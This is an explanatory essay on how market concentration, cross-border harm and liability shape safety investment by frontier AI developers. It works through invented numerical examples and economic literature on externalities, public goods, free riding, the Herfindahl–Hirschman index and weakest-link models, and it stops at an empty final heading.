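# Market concentration, cross-border harm and safety investment in frontier AI

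## The question and the ideas it needs

Market concentration is how much of an activity a few producers account for. Economists usually study its effect on prices, but it is also relevant to how much producers harm other people, because a producer has much less reason to prevent harm to others than harm to itself. Only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and those systems could harm people far from the company and country that made them. Economists have asked whether a few large farms or factories take more care than many small ones, and the same question applies to AI companies.

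Two wheat farmers work on a dry, windy plain. When they leave ploughed fields bare, the wind lifts the sand and buries crops downwind. One farmer owns so much land that 90 percent of the damage from his sand falls on his own fields. The other has a small plot, so only 30 percent of the damage from his sand falls on his own crop, and his neighbours suffer the rest. Both could hold the soil by leaving strips of stubble between the ploughed bands, but they would lose the wheat that could have grown there. Suppose the strips cost $60 in lost wheat for every $100 of damage they prevent. Counting everybody's fields, both farmers should leave them. The large owner does, because he gives up $60 to save himself $90, but the small owner ploughs the strips because leaving them would save him only $30 for the same $60.

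The large farmer need not be kinder or better informed for this to happen. The figures are invented, but Hansen and Libecap (2003) proposed the same mechanism for the American plains in *Small Farms, Externalities, and the Dust Bowl of the 1930s*. In their account, a single farm covering a whole erosion-prone region would have had reason to take all the damage into account.

The farmers in this example do not race each other to market, never try to bargain, and live under one government. AI developers differ on all three points, and the answer for them depends heavily on those differences.

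### Harm that falls on others

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who decides on it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010), an introduction written for the International Monetary Fund, uses the standard example of a factory smokestack. The factory's owner weighs the price of his goods against his own costs but leaves out the costs his smoke imposes on others, such as a neighbour's less pleasant home, extra medical bills and lost tourism. He therefore produces more than he would if he paid for them. Externalities can also be beneficial. A company's research adds to general knowledge that other firms build on, so the company collects only part of the return and the market supplies too little research.

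To internalise a harm or benefit is to count it in one's own decision when it would otherwise fall on others unpriced. The large farmer internalises most of the harm from his sand because he owns the land it hits. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments make polluters internalise harm by taxing them the amount of the harm they do to others. On the plain, the small farmer would pay $70 in tax for each $100 of damage his sand does. The strips would then save him $100 ($30 of his own crop and $70 of tax), so he would leave them whatever the size of his farm.

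Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the parties might also settle the matter by contract. If cleaner air would add $100 to a landlord's rents and cost the factory $60 in profit, the landlord can pay the factory any amount between those two figures to clean up, and both will be better off. Helbling says such a bargain requires clear property rights, low negotiating costs, and neither side knowing something relevant that the other does not. He adds that a bargain is unlikely to work if nobody can verify that the polluter did what he promised.

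Concentration is one of several ways to internalise harm, and a government that could tax the harm accurately would usually not choose it. It becomes worth considering where taxes and bargains fail.

A spillover is an effect that crosses from one firm or country to another. The effect may be harm, as when a river carries one country's waste into the next, or knowledge, as when a company copies a testing method that its rival published. Harmful spillovers lead to too much of the activity that causes them, while knowledge spillovers lead to too little research, including safety research. Once the research exists, though, everyone is better off if it spreads. Patents let an inventor keep more of the return, but Helbling notes that such rights are hard to define for basic research, which typically needs subsidy.

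### Public goods and free riding

A public good benefits everyone, because nobody can exclude people who don't pay for it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war as global examples. A lower chance of a catastrophe caused by AI would be another.

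Public goods invite free riding, which means contributing less because others' contributions benefit you anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that together produce the temptation:

- what each member receives depends mainly on what the others put in;
- a member's own contribution probably costs that member more than it returns to them;
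- whether one member contributes hardly affects whether the others do.

A member of such a group can reason that if the others supply the good, he will get it for free, and if they do not, his own effort will not produce it. Either way, he is better off keeping his money. If everyone reasons this way, the good may never be produced. This is still called a free rider problem, even though nobody has benefited from anyone else's contribution.

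The temptation to free-ride depends on the size of the group. When millions of taxpayers fund a police force, one of them can evade the tax and stay just as safe. If there were no police, the same person might well join a few neighbours to patrol the street, because in a small group his own hours would make him noticeably safer.

People and firms can contribute to a public good by holding back, as when a factory limits its smoke, as well as by paying into a fund. The farmer who leaves stubble strips contributes in this way, and the farmer who ploughs to the edge of his plot benefits from his neighbours' restraint. "Too much harm" and "too little of a public good" often describe the same situation and are used interchangeably in the literature.

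Safety investment is money, computing power, staff time or delay spent on lowering the risk of harm. An AI company that holds back a finished model for another month of testing is making a safety investment, because it gives up a month of sales. Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little safety investment, because the company bears the whole cost and captures only part of the benefit. That seems right for only some safety work. Customers will pay for a chatbot that doesn't invent facts, so a company has a commercial reason to fix that problem. They have much less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder for a stranger to misuse against third parties. How far the public-good argument applies depends on how much safety work protects third parties rather than customers.

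Blomquist and colleagues also use the economist Mancur Olson's idea connecting public goods to size. Some actors are large enough, and gain enough from a public good, to supply it whatever others do. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". For example, a shipping company that owns most of the vessels on a coast may build a lighthouse itself, even though other captains will free ride by using it without contributing.

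### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all producers' market shares. With shares written as fractions, the index runs from near 0, for many small producers, to 1, for a single producer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page uses percentages instead, which makes the index 10,000 times larger.

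| Market shares | Calculation | Index | On the 10,000 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal firms | 10 × 0.10² | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| Four equal firms | 4 × 0.25² | 0.25 | 2,500 |
| 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent | 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 | 0.26 | 2,600 |
| 50, 30 and 20 percent | 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 | 0.38 | 3,800 |
| One firm | 1² | 1 | 10,000 |

The index for *n* equal firms is 1/*n*, so a market with an index of 0.38 is about as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal firms (1 divided by 0.38), although the market in the table has three firms. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when firms disappear and also when the remaining firms become more unequal.

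The U.S. Department of Justice generally regards a market as moderately concentrated if its index is between 0.10 and 0.18, and highly concentrated if it is above 0.18. A market of five equal firms has an index of 0.20, so it counts as highly concentrated. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, a formula given in the department's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 U.S. merger rules. If two of four equal firms merge, the index rises by 2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.125, from 0.25 to 0.375.

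The index is calculated from market shares, usually shares of sales, so a high value means that producers are large, but not necessarily that they bear the harm they cause. A paint company with half the country's customers may suffer none of the damage from its own fumes, while a farmer with a tiny fraction of the world's wheat may suffer nearly all the damage from his own sand.

### Three effects of concentration

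When an industry becomes more concentrated, three things may change, and it is easy to credit one of them with the work of another.

Each remaining producer may bear a larger own share of the harm, meaning the fraction of the total harm from its activity that it suffers itself. In the farm example, if the small farmer buys the field downwind, sand that used to bury a neighbour's wheat now buries his own. But buying a field of the same size two hundred miles away would not change his reasons for ploughing.

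A producer may also face fewer rivals to race. A company has a reason to cut testing short if it expects a competitor to reach customers first, and that reason weakens if the competitor goes away, even if the company's own share of any harm stays the same. But losing a rival does not always favour caution. Where buyers can judge safety and care about it, firms compete on safety too, and a firm whose customers have nowhere else to go can be careless without losing them.

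There may also be fewer parties to an agreement. David Hume gave an example of why this matters around 1740, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each easily learns what the other intends and sees that the whole project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand owners cannot, because the plan is too complicated to arrange and each looks for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest. But the two groups differ in their stakes as well as their number, since each of two owners gets half the benefit of draining the meadow and each of a thousand gets a thousandth. Isolating the effect of number would require changing it while holding each owner's stake fixed.

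Competition authorities distinguish two harms that a merger can cause. The U.S. Department of Justice warns that a merger in a highly concentrated market may end substantial competition between the merging firms, and may also increase coordination among the remaining competitors. It worries that firms that coordinate will overcharge. Having few competitors could also help companies agree to test their products for longer. It could equally help them agree to test less, if the harm from skimping falls on outsiders.

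These effects can work against each other in a single case. If five equal AI developers become two equal ones, the index rises from 0.20 to 0.50. For a catastrophe that would strike the whole world, each company's own share barely changes, because its owners and staff are a minute fraction of humanity both before and after. Each company now has one rival instead of four, but that rival may be right behind it, and the prize for beating it is larger. Agreement is simpler because only one pair of companies has to trust each other, instead of ten. The large rise in the index therefore doesn't show, by itself, whether anyone is safer.

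### Why borders matter

Companies answer to their owners and customers, and governments answer to their residents, so neither counts harm abroad in full. A company gives less weight to harm to people who cannot withhold money from it, while a government gives less weight to harm to foreigners. A company with many customers overseas therefore has some reason to avoid hurting them that its own government may lack.

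Borders also limit what concentration can achieve. Suppose a single company makes a hazardous product for the whole world, the harm falls evenly on everyone, and the company's home country has 5 percent of the world's people. The government taxes the company for all the harm to that country's residents. This still leaves 95 percent of the harm uncounted, even though the index is at its maximum of 1 and the government has done exactly what Pigou recommended. Helbling describes greenhouse gases in much this way: the harm falls on the whole world, and few mechanisms exist to make those who benefit from the emissions take it into account. Firms may also relocate to avoid a country's strict rules.

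Blomquist and colleagues point to the stark gap between nations that develop frontier AI and nations that mainly use it, and observe that this gap can confine cooperation on safety to a few key decision-makers. Having fewer parties makes negotiation quicker, but it also leaves out most of the people who would bear the harm, and an agreement that suits every negotiator may do little for those people.

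Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, fit this description closely enough to raise the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) classes the problem as a market failure because many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so the cost of developing a product does not reflect its total cost to society. Companies may therefore, it says, have too little incentive to reduce those harms, especially when they are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The report adds that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, and that governments may face the same trade-off with one another.

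## Public-goods models: few providers and many

The wheat farmers could either leave the stubble or plough it. Most precautions come in degrees, so a producer also has to decide how much precaution to take. The small model below gives an exact relationship between that decision and the producer's own share, but it is only an illustration with invented figures.

### The own-share rule

Several fish farms share a bay, and waste from their pens pollutes the water. Together, the farms bear a fraction *f* of the damage, called the industry share, through harm to their fish. Outsiders such as villagers, swimmers and crab fishermen bear the rest. The waste mixes evenly through the bay. A farm with market share *s* has a fraction *s* of the farmed fish, so it suffers *f* × *s* of the damage from any waste, its own or a neighbour's.

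Each farm can filter its waste. Let *a* stand for the amount of filtering, or abatement, per unit of the farm's size. It costs (*c*/2)*a*² per unit of size, so each further step costs more than the one before. It removes harm worth *b* × *a*, so each further step does the same amount of good. The farm's choice follows:

1. A farm of size *s* pays *s* × (*c*/2)*a*² and removes harm worth *s* × *b* × *a*.
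2. It would have borne only *f* × *s* of that harm, so it saves itself *f* × *b* × *s*² × *a*.
3. It keeps adding filters until a little more abatement costs as much as it saves. The extra cost is *s* × *c* × *a* and the extra saving is *f* × *b* × *s*², which gives *a* = *f* × *b* × *s* / *c*.
4. If the farm counted everybody's losses, the extra saving would be *s* × *b*, and it would choose *a* = *b*/*c*.

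Each farm therefore does a fraction *f* × *s* of the abatement that would be best for everyone. The industry's total is the sum of these fractions, each weighted by the farm's market share *s*. This weighting squares the market shares, and the sum of the squared shares is the concentration index (HHI). The industry as a whole therefore provides a fraction *f* × HHI of the optimum.

| Farms in the bay | Index | Share of the optimum if *f* = 0.2 | Share of the optimum if *f* = 1 |
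|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal farms | 0.10 | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| Three equal farms | 0.33 | 6.7 percent | 33 percent |
| 50, 30 and 20 percent | 0.38 | 7.6 percent | 38 percent |
| One farm | 1 | 20 percent | 100 percent |

When *f* is 0.2, a monopolist filters ten times as much as ten equal farms, but it still ignores the four-fifths of the damage that falls on the villagers and other outsiders. A monopolist takes all the damage into account only when *f* is 1, as it would be if one farmer owned the whole windy plain. For a worldwide catastrophe, *f* is close to zero, so no merger could achieve much this way.

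In this example, a weak tax would increase abatement more than a merger would. If the government charged each of ten equal farms for half the harm it does to others, each would bear 2 percent of its harm directly and another 49 percent through the tax. Abatement would rise to 51 percent of the optimum, compared with 20 percent under an untaxed monopolist.

The rule depends on the waste mixing evenly. If each farm's waste harmed only that farm, ten small farms would filter as much as one large farm, and the index would be irrelevant. The rule also holds the industry's output fixed, although a monopolist would normally sell fewer fish at a higher price.

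The same reasoning applies to greenhouse gases when each government counts only the damage in its own country. However, in *Which Social Cost of Carbon?* (2016), Kotchen finds conditions under which counting damage worldwide serves a country's own interest. In *Tiered Climate Clubs* (2024), Iverson estimates that a scheme led by the United States and the European Union could achieve four and a half times as much abatement as countries acting without coordination.

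### Olson on small groups and large members

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) gives a more general version of the own-share rule. A member who receives a fraction *F* of the group's gain will buy more of a public good until *F* times the group's gain from one more unit equals the cost of that unit. Olson was more interested in whether anyone would provide the good at all. The first unit is often expensive, because somebody has to set up an organisation or because the good, like a lighthouse, is useless until it is finished. If the good costs *C* and is worth *V* to the whole group, a member whose share *F* is larger than *C*/*V* gains by paying for all of it.

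Suppose a sea wall costs $300,000 and would save the landowners behind it $1 million. Any owner who would receive more than 30 percent of the saving will build the wall alone. Four equal owners would each receive 25 percent, so none of them builds it. If there are instead seven owners, one with 40 percent of the land and six with 10 percent each, the largest owner builds the wall, even though the group has more members and a lower concentration index (0.22 against 0.25). When a good is all-or-nothing, the largest single stake is what matters, so the index can be misleading.

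The four equal owners may still get their wall. Olson thought the outcome was indeterminate in medium-sized groups, where no member would pay the whole cost alone but everyone notices when one stops paying. The others may then stop too, and a member who expects this may keep paying. In a very large group nobody notices, so nobody contributes unless someone compels or separately rewards them.

Olson also concluded that larger groups do less for their common interest. This clearly holds when a fixed gain is divided among more people, because each person's stake shrinks, but less clearly when new members bring stakes of their own. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, works out a case with identical members whose efforts add up. As the group grows, the total effort they supply stays the same, while the amount they ought to supply rises. If ten more houses go up behind a sea wall,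 the original owners have as much to lose as before and as much reason to pay for the wall. An industry can likewise become less concentrated in two ways. Splitting a firm in two leaves each part with half the stake, while a newcomer that puts its own property at risk leaves the incumbents' stakes unchanged.

Olson argued that even small groups usually supply too little of a public good, because whoever pays for it ignores the benefit to the others. The burden also falls unevenly. Once the largest member has bought as much as it wants, the small members already have more than they would have bought for themselves, so they pay nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, but said he meant no moral judgement by the word.

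He distinguished such groups from cartels. Firms that want a higher price would like their rivals to disappear, and their agreement needs nearly every firm, because one outsider can expand and take the sales they give up. People who want a public good usually welcome new members and can tolerate a few who stay out, since an outsider's use of the good doesn't reduce theirs. A costly precaution in a competitive industry shares features with both cases. A fish farm that refuses to filter doesn't undo its neighbours' filtering, but it can sell cheaper fish and take their customers. One holdout may therefore be enough to break an agreement on precautions, even if all the firms would like cleaner water.

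### Large allies and small ones

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this reasoning to countries that share a defence. In their example, two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, face the same costs and the same enemy. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 100 ships and Little Atlantis would buy 30. If they kept those fleets after forming an alliance, each would have the protection of 130 ships and would value the last few at less than they cost. Big Atlantis would cut back until the joint fleet had 100 ships. Little Atlantis, which would never have paid for more than 30, would then have no reason to buy any, so Big Atlantis would end up paying for all 100.

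The result is less extreme if spending on ships makes Big Atlantis feel poorer and free protection makes Little Atlantis feel richer, because Little Atlantis then spends part of its gain on defence. But Big Atlantis still bears a disproportionate share of the burden. Bargaining doesn't help it much, because withdrawing its fleet would hurt Big Atlantis most, and even a successful threat would only get a few ships from a small country.

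Olson and Zeckhauser tested the idea on the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). In 1964 the United States, which had by far the largest economy, spent 9.0 percent of its national product on defence. Britain spent 7.0 percent, Germany 5.5, Belgium 3.7, Denmark 3.3, and Luxembourg, the smallest of the 14 members they counted, 1.7. The correlation between members' rankings by size of economy and by percentage spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. The correlation for 1960 was 0.635. Both were statistically significant at the 5 percent level on a one-sided test.

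With only 14 countries, a single country can change the result a lot. Leaving the United States out of the 1964 table lowers the correlation to about 0.36, which is too low to pass the same test, while leaving out Portugal instead raises it to about 0.73. Portugal had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest defence percentage. Olson and Zeckhauser explained cases like this by the fact that an ally's army can serve its own purposes as well as the common one, and Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola. The data fit a pattern in which one very large ally carries a great deal of the burden, but they are weaker evidence on whether the fifth-largest ally carries more than the tenth.

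Olson and Zeckhauser's better evidence comes from the allies' common pipelines and supply depots. Each country paid for its own forces in full, but the allies divided the bill for these shared facilities by negotiated percentages, so a country that wanted another pipeline paid only part of its price. In 1960 the United States had about 63 percent of the allies' combined income and accounted for about 74 percent of their military budgets, but it paid only 37 percent of the bill for shared facilities. The correlation between a country's size and the percentage of its income it paid for those facilities was -0.538.

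The same allies thus divided the burden in opposite ways under different payment rules, which is hard to explain by greater American generosity. Cost sharing may not be the full explanation either, because the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually belonged to their host countries, so the smaller allies also gained private benefits.

Olson and Zeckhauser found a weaker pattern elsewhere. Among 97 members of the United Nations, larger economies tended to pay more relative to their assigned contributions (a correlation of 0.404). For foreign aid, the correlation was 0.770 in one dataset and 0.439 in another, though the lower figure was not statistically significant. They suggested that aid to former colonies often served the donor's own interests, which gave even small donors a reason to pay.

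They concluded that members will supply the right amount only if each pays the same share of the cost of an extra unit as it receives of the benefit. They also concluded that merging members into a union can help, because the union counts benefits that its parts ignored when deciding separately. They recommended this particularly for the smaller NATO countries, so concentration among small contributors could be useful even where one large contributor already dominated. Countries that remain separate have to agree voluntarily, and Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, found that without penalties for outsiders, the only stable climate coalitions do very little.

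### When moving wealth changes nothing

So far larger members have contributed more, but moving resources from a small contributor to a large one often won't raise total contributions. The economist Peter Warr showed in 1983 that moving income among people who all contribute to a public good leaves the total contributed unchanged. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended this result, which economists now call the neutrality theorem.

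A two-person example shows why. Ann and Ben each have $60 to divide between private spending and a lighthouse they both use. Suppose each person's satisfaction equals their private spending multiplied by total spending on the lighthouse. If Ann has wealth *w* and gives *g* while Ben gives *h*, her satisfaction is (*w* − *g*) × (*g* + *h*). This is largest when the two factors are equal, so Ann gives until her private spending equals the total spent on the lighthouse. Ben does the same, so their $120 splits into three equal parts: $40 for Ann, $40 for Ben and $40 for the lighthouse.

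If $15 is now moved from Ben to Ann, she has $75 and he has $45. The three equal parts are still $40 each, so Ann must give $35 and Ben $5. Ann gives $15 more and Ben $15 less, so their total giving is unchanged. Their private spending hasn't changed either, so neither is better or worse off.

| Ann's and Ben's wealth | Index of their wealth | Ann gives | Ben gives | Spent on the lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
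| $60 and $60 | 0.50 | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| $75 and $45 | 0.53 | $35 | $5 | $40 |
| $90 and $30 | 0.63 | $45 | $0 | $45 |
| $120 and $0 | 1 | $60 | $0 | $60 |

Total spending on the lighthouse changes only once Ben stops giving. With $30, he would like to take money out of the lighthouse, but he can't give less than nothing, so he no longer offsets what Ann adds. If Ann owns everything, she spends $60 on the lighthouse, which is also the best total for the two of them together. But this outcome is bad for Ben, who benefits from the lighthouse but has no money left.

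The lighthouse also gets less when the same $120 is divided among more people. One person with all the money would contribute $60, and two people with $60 each would contribute $40 in total. Five people with $24 each would keep $20 apiece for private spending and contribute only $20 in total.

The fish-farm example assumed that a farm gained the same amount from each step of filtering whatever its neighbours did, so it never cut back when they did more. The theorem drops this assumption, and Ann and Ben each cut back dollar for dollar when the other gives more. That change alone would not make concentration irrelevant in the bay. If further cleaning became less valuable as the water got cleaner, but each farm's costs still rose in the same way, merging farms would still increase filtering, only by less. Full neutrality also requires that a dollar buys the same amount of the public good whoever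 gives it, and that transferring money does not change who is exposed to the harm.

That last condition often fails when firms grow, as it does when the wheat farmer buys the field downwind. The neutrality theorem would be a better guide if he had only received his neighbour's savings.

The theorem can also fail when producers are large. It assumes that contributors ignore any effect of their gifts on the relative prices of other goods, which is reasonable for a household but doubtful for a firm with half the market. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* proves that neutrality fails if contributors take that effect into account, even when they are all identical countries. Secrecy can also make neutrality fail. In *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, contributors don't know one another's incomes, and redistribution can raise or lower the total even if the same people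 keep giving.

### When the weakest or the best provider decides

In all these examples the contributions add up, which fits waste in a bay but not every kind of safety. Varian uses a city's defences to illustrate the alternatives. If all the builders' work adds to the strength of a wall, the city's safety depends on their total effort. If attackers can climb over at the lowest point, it depends on the weakest builder. If the city has several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters, so safety depends on the best builder. AI companies may face all three cases. If several companies hold equally dangerous models, whether a thief gets a copy depends on the company with the poorest security. But only one company needs to develop a testing method that everyone can use.

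Jack Hirshleifer introduced the names "weakest link" and "best shot" for these rules in a 1983 article, and redrew its weakest-link diagram in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985). Varian later applied them to computer systems that depend on several people's care. The example here uses his set-up with invented numbers. Two firms rely on a system, and *x* units of effort leave a failure chance of 1/(1 + *x*). The system always fails with no effort, half the time with one unit, and a quarter of the time with three. Each unit of effort costs $1 million. If the system works, one firm gains $9 million and the other $16 million.

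**Total effort.** Alone, the $16 million firm would supply 3 units. At that point, more effort reduces the chance of failure at a rate of one-sixteenth per unit, which is worth exactly $1 million to the firm. The $9 million firm would stop at 2 units. When their efforts add up, the larger firm supplies all 3 units, the smaller firm supplies none, and the system works 75 percent of the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its own effort alone. A single owner of both firms would have $25 million at stake and would supply 4 units, so the system would work 80 percent of the time.

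In the **weakest-link** case, only the lower of the two efforts counts, so neither firm will exceed the other's effort. The smaller firm won't go above 2 units, so the best they can reach is 2 each, and the system then works 67 percent of the time. They could also get stuck at 1 each, or at zero, since neither gains by raising its effort alone. Hirshleifer took the highest of these outcomes as the likely one, and Varian shows that the firms reach it if one moves first and the other can see its choice. A single owner would raise both efforts to about 2.5 units, and the system would work 72 percent of the time.

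Under **best shot**, only the higher effort counts. Varian treats this case as equivalent to total effort, with the $16 million firm supplying 3 units. But there is another equilibrium, in which the $9 million firm supplies 2 units and the larger firm supplies none. If efforts added up, the larger firm would add a third unit. Under best shot, it would have to pay for all 3 units itself to improve on the smaller firm's 2, and the improvement isn't worth $3 million to it. The system may therefore work either 75 or 67 percent of the time, depending on which firm supplies the effort.

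In the next table, the firms' combined stake stays at $25 million and only its division among them changes. For the weakest-link case, the table shows the best outcome the firms can sustain.

| Stakes in $ million | Total effort | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 and 12.5 | 72 percent | 72 percent | 72 percent |
| 16 and 9 | 75 percent | 67 percent | 75 or 67 percent |
| 21 and 4 | 78 percent | 50 percent | 78 percent |
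| One owner | 80 percent | 72 percent | 80 percent |

More unequal stakes help when firms' efforts add up but hurt when the outcome depends on the lowest effort (weakest link), because the firm with less to lose takes less care. When only the highest effort counts (best shot), moderate inequality leaves it unclear which firm will act, but a firm with $21 million at stake is better off doing the work itself than relying on a neighbour that would supply only 1 unit.

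A merger can solve the weakest-link problem only if it includes the weakest firm. Suppose three firms have stakes of $12 million, $9 million and $4 million, and the two larger ones merge. The concentration index of their stakes rises from 0.39 to 0.73, but the $4 million firm still supplies 1 unit and the system still fails half the time.

The effect of adding firms also depends on how their efforts combine. Varian considers firms that value the system equally but differ in how much effort costs them. When efforts add up, reliability tends to rise with the number of firms, because a larger group is more likely to include one that can do the work cheaply. It tends to fall when reliability depends on the weakest link, since a larger group is also more likely to include a firm for which effort is expensive. For example, a firm with $16 million at stake that pays $4 million for each unit of effort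 stops after 1 unit. Adding it to a weakest-link system whose other members would each supply 3 units cuts reliability from 75 percent to 50 percent.

A firm with a large stake may contribute nothing, even when reliability depends on total effort, because the order of decisions matters. Suppose the $16 million firm can publicly commit itself before the $9 million firm decides. If it supplies 3 units, it can expect $12 million from the system, or $9 million after $3 million in costs. If it supplies nothing, the smaller firm will supply 2 units, and the larger firm can expect $10.7 million at no cost. It therefore supplies nothing, and reliability falls from 75 percent to 67 percent. With stakes of $21 million and $4 million, the larger firm does better by contributing, because the smaller firm would supply too little on its own. Varian advises anyone who wants a secure system to make the firm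 that gains least from its own effort move first.

Several capable providers can also be worse than one. Organisations often assign two people to a critical task so that either can catch what the other misses. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding people can make such a system less reliable, because each relies on the others to do the work.

Real cases often fall between these rules. Hirshleifer described the range between total effort and weakest link by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. If all the weights are 1, the contributions add up, while if the smallest has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, only the smallest counts. Weights that decline gradually describe a system in which everyone's effort helps but the smallest contribution matters most. Arce and Sandler (2001) say in *Transnational public goods* that such mixed cases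 are common between countries, and they list dike building, atmospheric monitoring and computer viruses among the areas where weaker or better contributions carry extra weight.

People seem to respond to these differences. In the laboratory experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

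## Models of firms: market power, liability and the timing of release

In the public-goods model, a fish farm filters more as it grows because more of the damage falls on its own fish. A larger firm may also cause less harm for reasons unrelated to who suffers it. Market power can lead it to sell less, a large volume of sales makes some precautions cheaper per customer, and high profits give it more to lose if it causes harm. An outside observer can mistake these effects for the firm internalising the harm.

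### Selling less

Suppose one town buys all the fish from the bay. Each tonne costs $20 to raise. At that price the town buys 80 tonnes, and it buys one tonne less for every dollar increase in price. Competing farms sell at cost, so they raise 80 tonnes in total. A single owner earns the most by charging $60 a tonne and selling 40 tonnes.

If each tonne does $40 of damage to outsiders, the monopolist's 40 tonnes happens to be the right amount, because the last buyer values a tonne at $60, which equals its full cost, including the damage. The owner ignores this damage and limits output only to keep the price up. If the damage were $10 per tonne, the right amount would be 70 tonnes, and the monopolist would raise far too few. If it were $60, the right amount would be 20 tonnes, and the monopolist would raise twice as many as it should.

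James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that taxing a polluting monopolist can therefore make matters worse. In the $40 case, Pigou's tax of $40 a tonne would lead the owner to cut output from 40 tonnes to 20. The town would lose fish worth more than their full cost, including the damage, for a net loss of $200.

Restricting output reduces harm only when harm rises with sales. A fish farm that halves its output produces roughly half as much waste. But an AI company that doubles its prices and loses half its subscribers does little to stop someone who needs only one subscription to plan an attack.

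### Spreading the cost of a precaution

Some precautions, such as redesigning a product or testing an AI model before release, cost the same however much a firm sells. Suppose a redesign costs $12 million and is worth $3 a unit to the firm, because the firm pays less compensation and customers will pay more for a safer product. The firm profits from the redesign only if it sells more than 4 million units. A single firm that sells 10 million units would therefore make the redesign, while five firms that sell 2 million each would not, because each would recover only $6 million of the cost.

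*Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) includes a fixed cost of this kind in a model of competing firms. Each firm chooses how much to spend on safety, sees what its rivals chose, and then decides how much to produce. Firms must compensate the people they hurt, but lawsuits are costly and leave some losses uncovered. Consumers foresee those losses and pay less for a dangerous product. If the products remain as similar to each other as before, adding firms always lowers each firm's spending on safety, because each firm sells less.

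That drop isn't necessarily a market failure. Five separate redesigns would cost $60 million and yield the same $30 million of benefit, so it would be wasteful for all five firms to buy one. Daughety and Reinganum compare the market with a planner who can set safety levels but not output or the number of firms. This planner also wants less safety effort per firm as the number of firms grows.

Competing firms can spend more on safety than the planner would, because a safer product takes customers from rivals. This is a gain to the firm but mostly a transfer from society's point of view. Firms overspend in this way when there are more than two of them and their products are sufficiently similar, but never when there are only two. Competition never pushes a firm's safety effort above what a monopolist would choose.

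All of this depends on customers being the people at risk. Motorists pay no more for petrol from a station with thick-walled underground tanks, although the neighbours' drinking water depends on those tanks. Daughety and Reinganum find that when products expose third parties to large harms, firms spend too little on safety, however many firms there are. Exposing more bystanders can even reduce safety effort when the firm has to compensate them. The extra liability raises the product's price and reduces sales, so the firm spreads the fixed cost over fewer units. A firm whose sales fell from 5 million units to 3 million would drop the $12 million redesign unless the redesign's value rose above $4 a unit.

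The fixed-cost argument for large firms is therefore strong for product quality and weaker for harm to outsiders. It also assumes that each firm must pay for its own precautions. If five firms could share one redesign, they would have the single firm's cost advantage without merging.

### Having more to lose

A company can make an extra $4 million by skipping a safety check, but doing so creates a 10 percent chance of an accident that would put it out of business. If its future profits are worth $100 million today, the expected loss from skipping the check is $10 million, so the company does the check. If new rivals reduce those future profits to $20 million, the expected loss falls to $2 million and the company skips it. In both cases, the company leaves the victims' losses out of its calculation.

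Michael Keeley used this reasoning in 1990 to explain why American banks had taken more risks as competition reduced the value of their charters, the licences that had protected their profits. Banks that expected lower future profits had less to lose by failing.

Large profits can make a company careful only if it already earns them. A challenger with no profits to protect loses little by taking risks, and the chance to win the leader's profits can make it reckless.

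### Limits on what a firm can lose

A company can lose no more than its total assets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when the harm exceeds those assets. A party is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full the damages a court orders.

Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 2 percent chance of causing $20 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save the victims $200 million on average. But the company can lose only its $1 billion, so the precaution would save it just $10 million on average, and it wouldn't buy it. A company worth more than $5 billion would.

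Size therefore helps here too, until a company's assets cover the harm it might do. No company's assets would cover a worldwide catastrophe. A large group can also put its hazardous business in a subsidiary that owns very little, which reduces the damages it could be made to pay.

Governments could require hazardous firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can lead firms to take more care, but may also shut out firms with few assets whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to help when insurers can observe how careful a firm is, because they can charge careless firms more. When insurers can't observe this, compulsory insurance weakens the firm's reason to be careful. An asset requirement strict enough to matter for AI would probably have the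 side effect of concentrating the market among fewer developers.

A company that becomes dominant has more future profit to protect, but it may also come to expect a government rescue, since a government is more likely to step in if hospitals and banks all run on the company's software. In the earlier example, a company with $100 million of future profits would gain $4 million by skipping a safety check, but its expected loss would be $10 million. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the government would save it, the expected loss falls to $3 million. That is less than the gain, so it skips the check.

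### One developer: release now or test first

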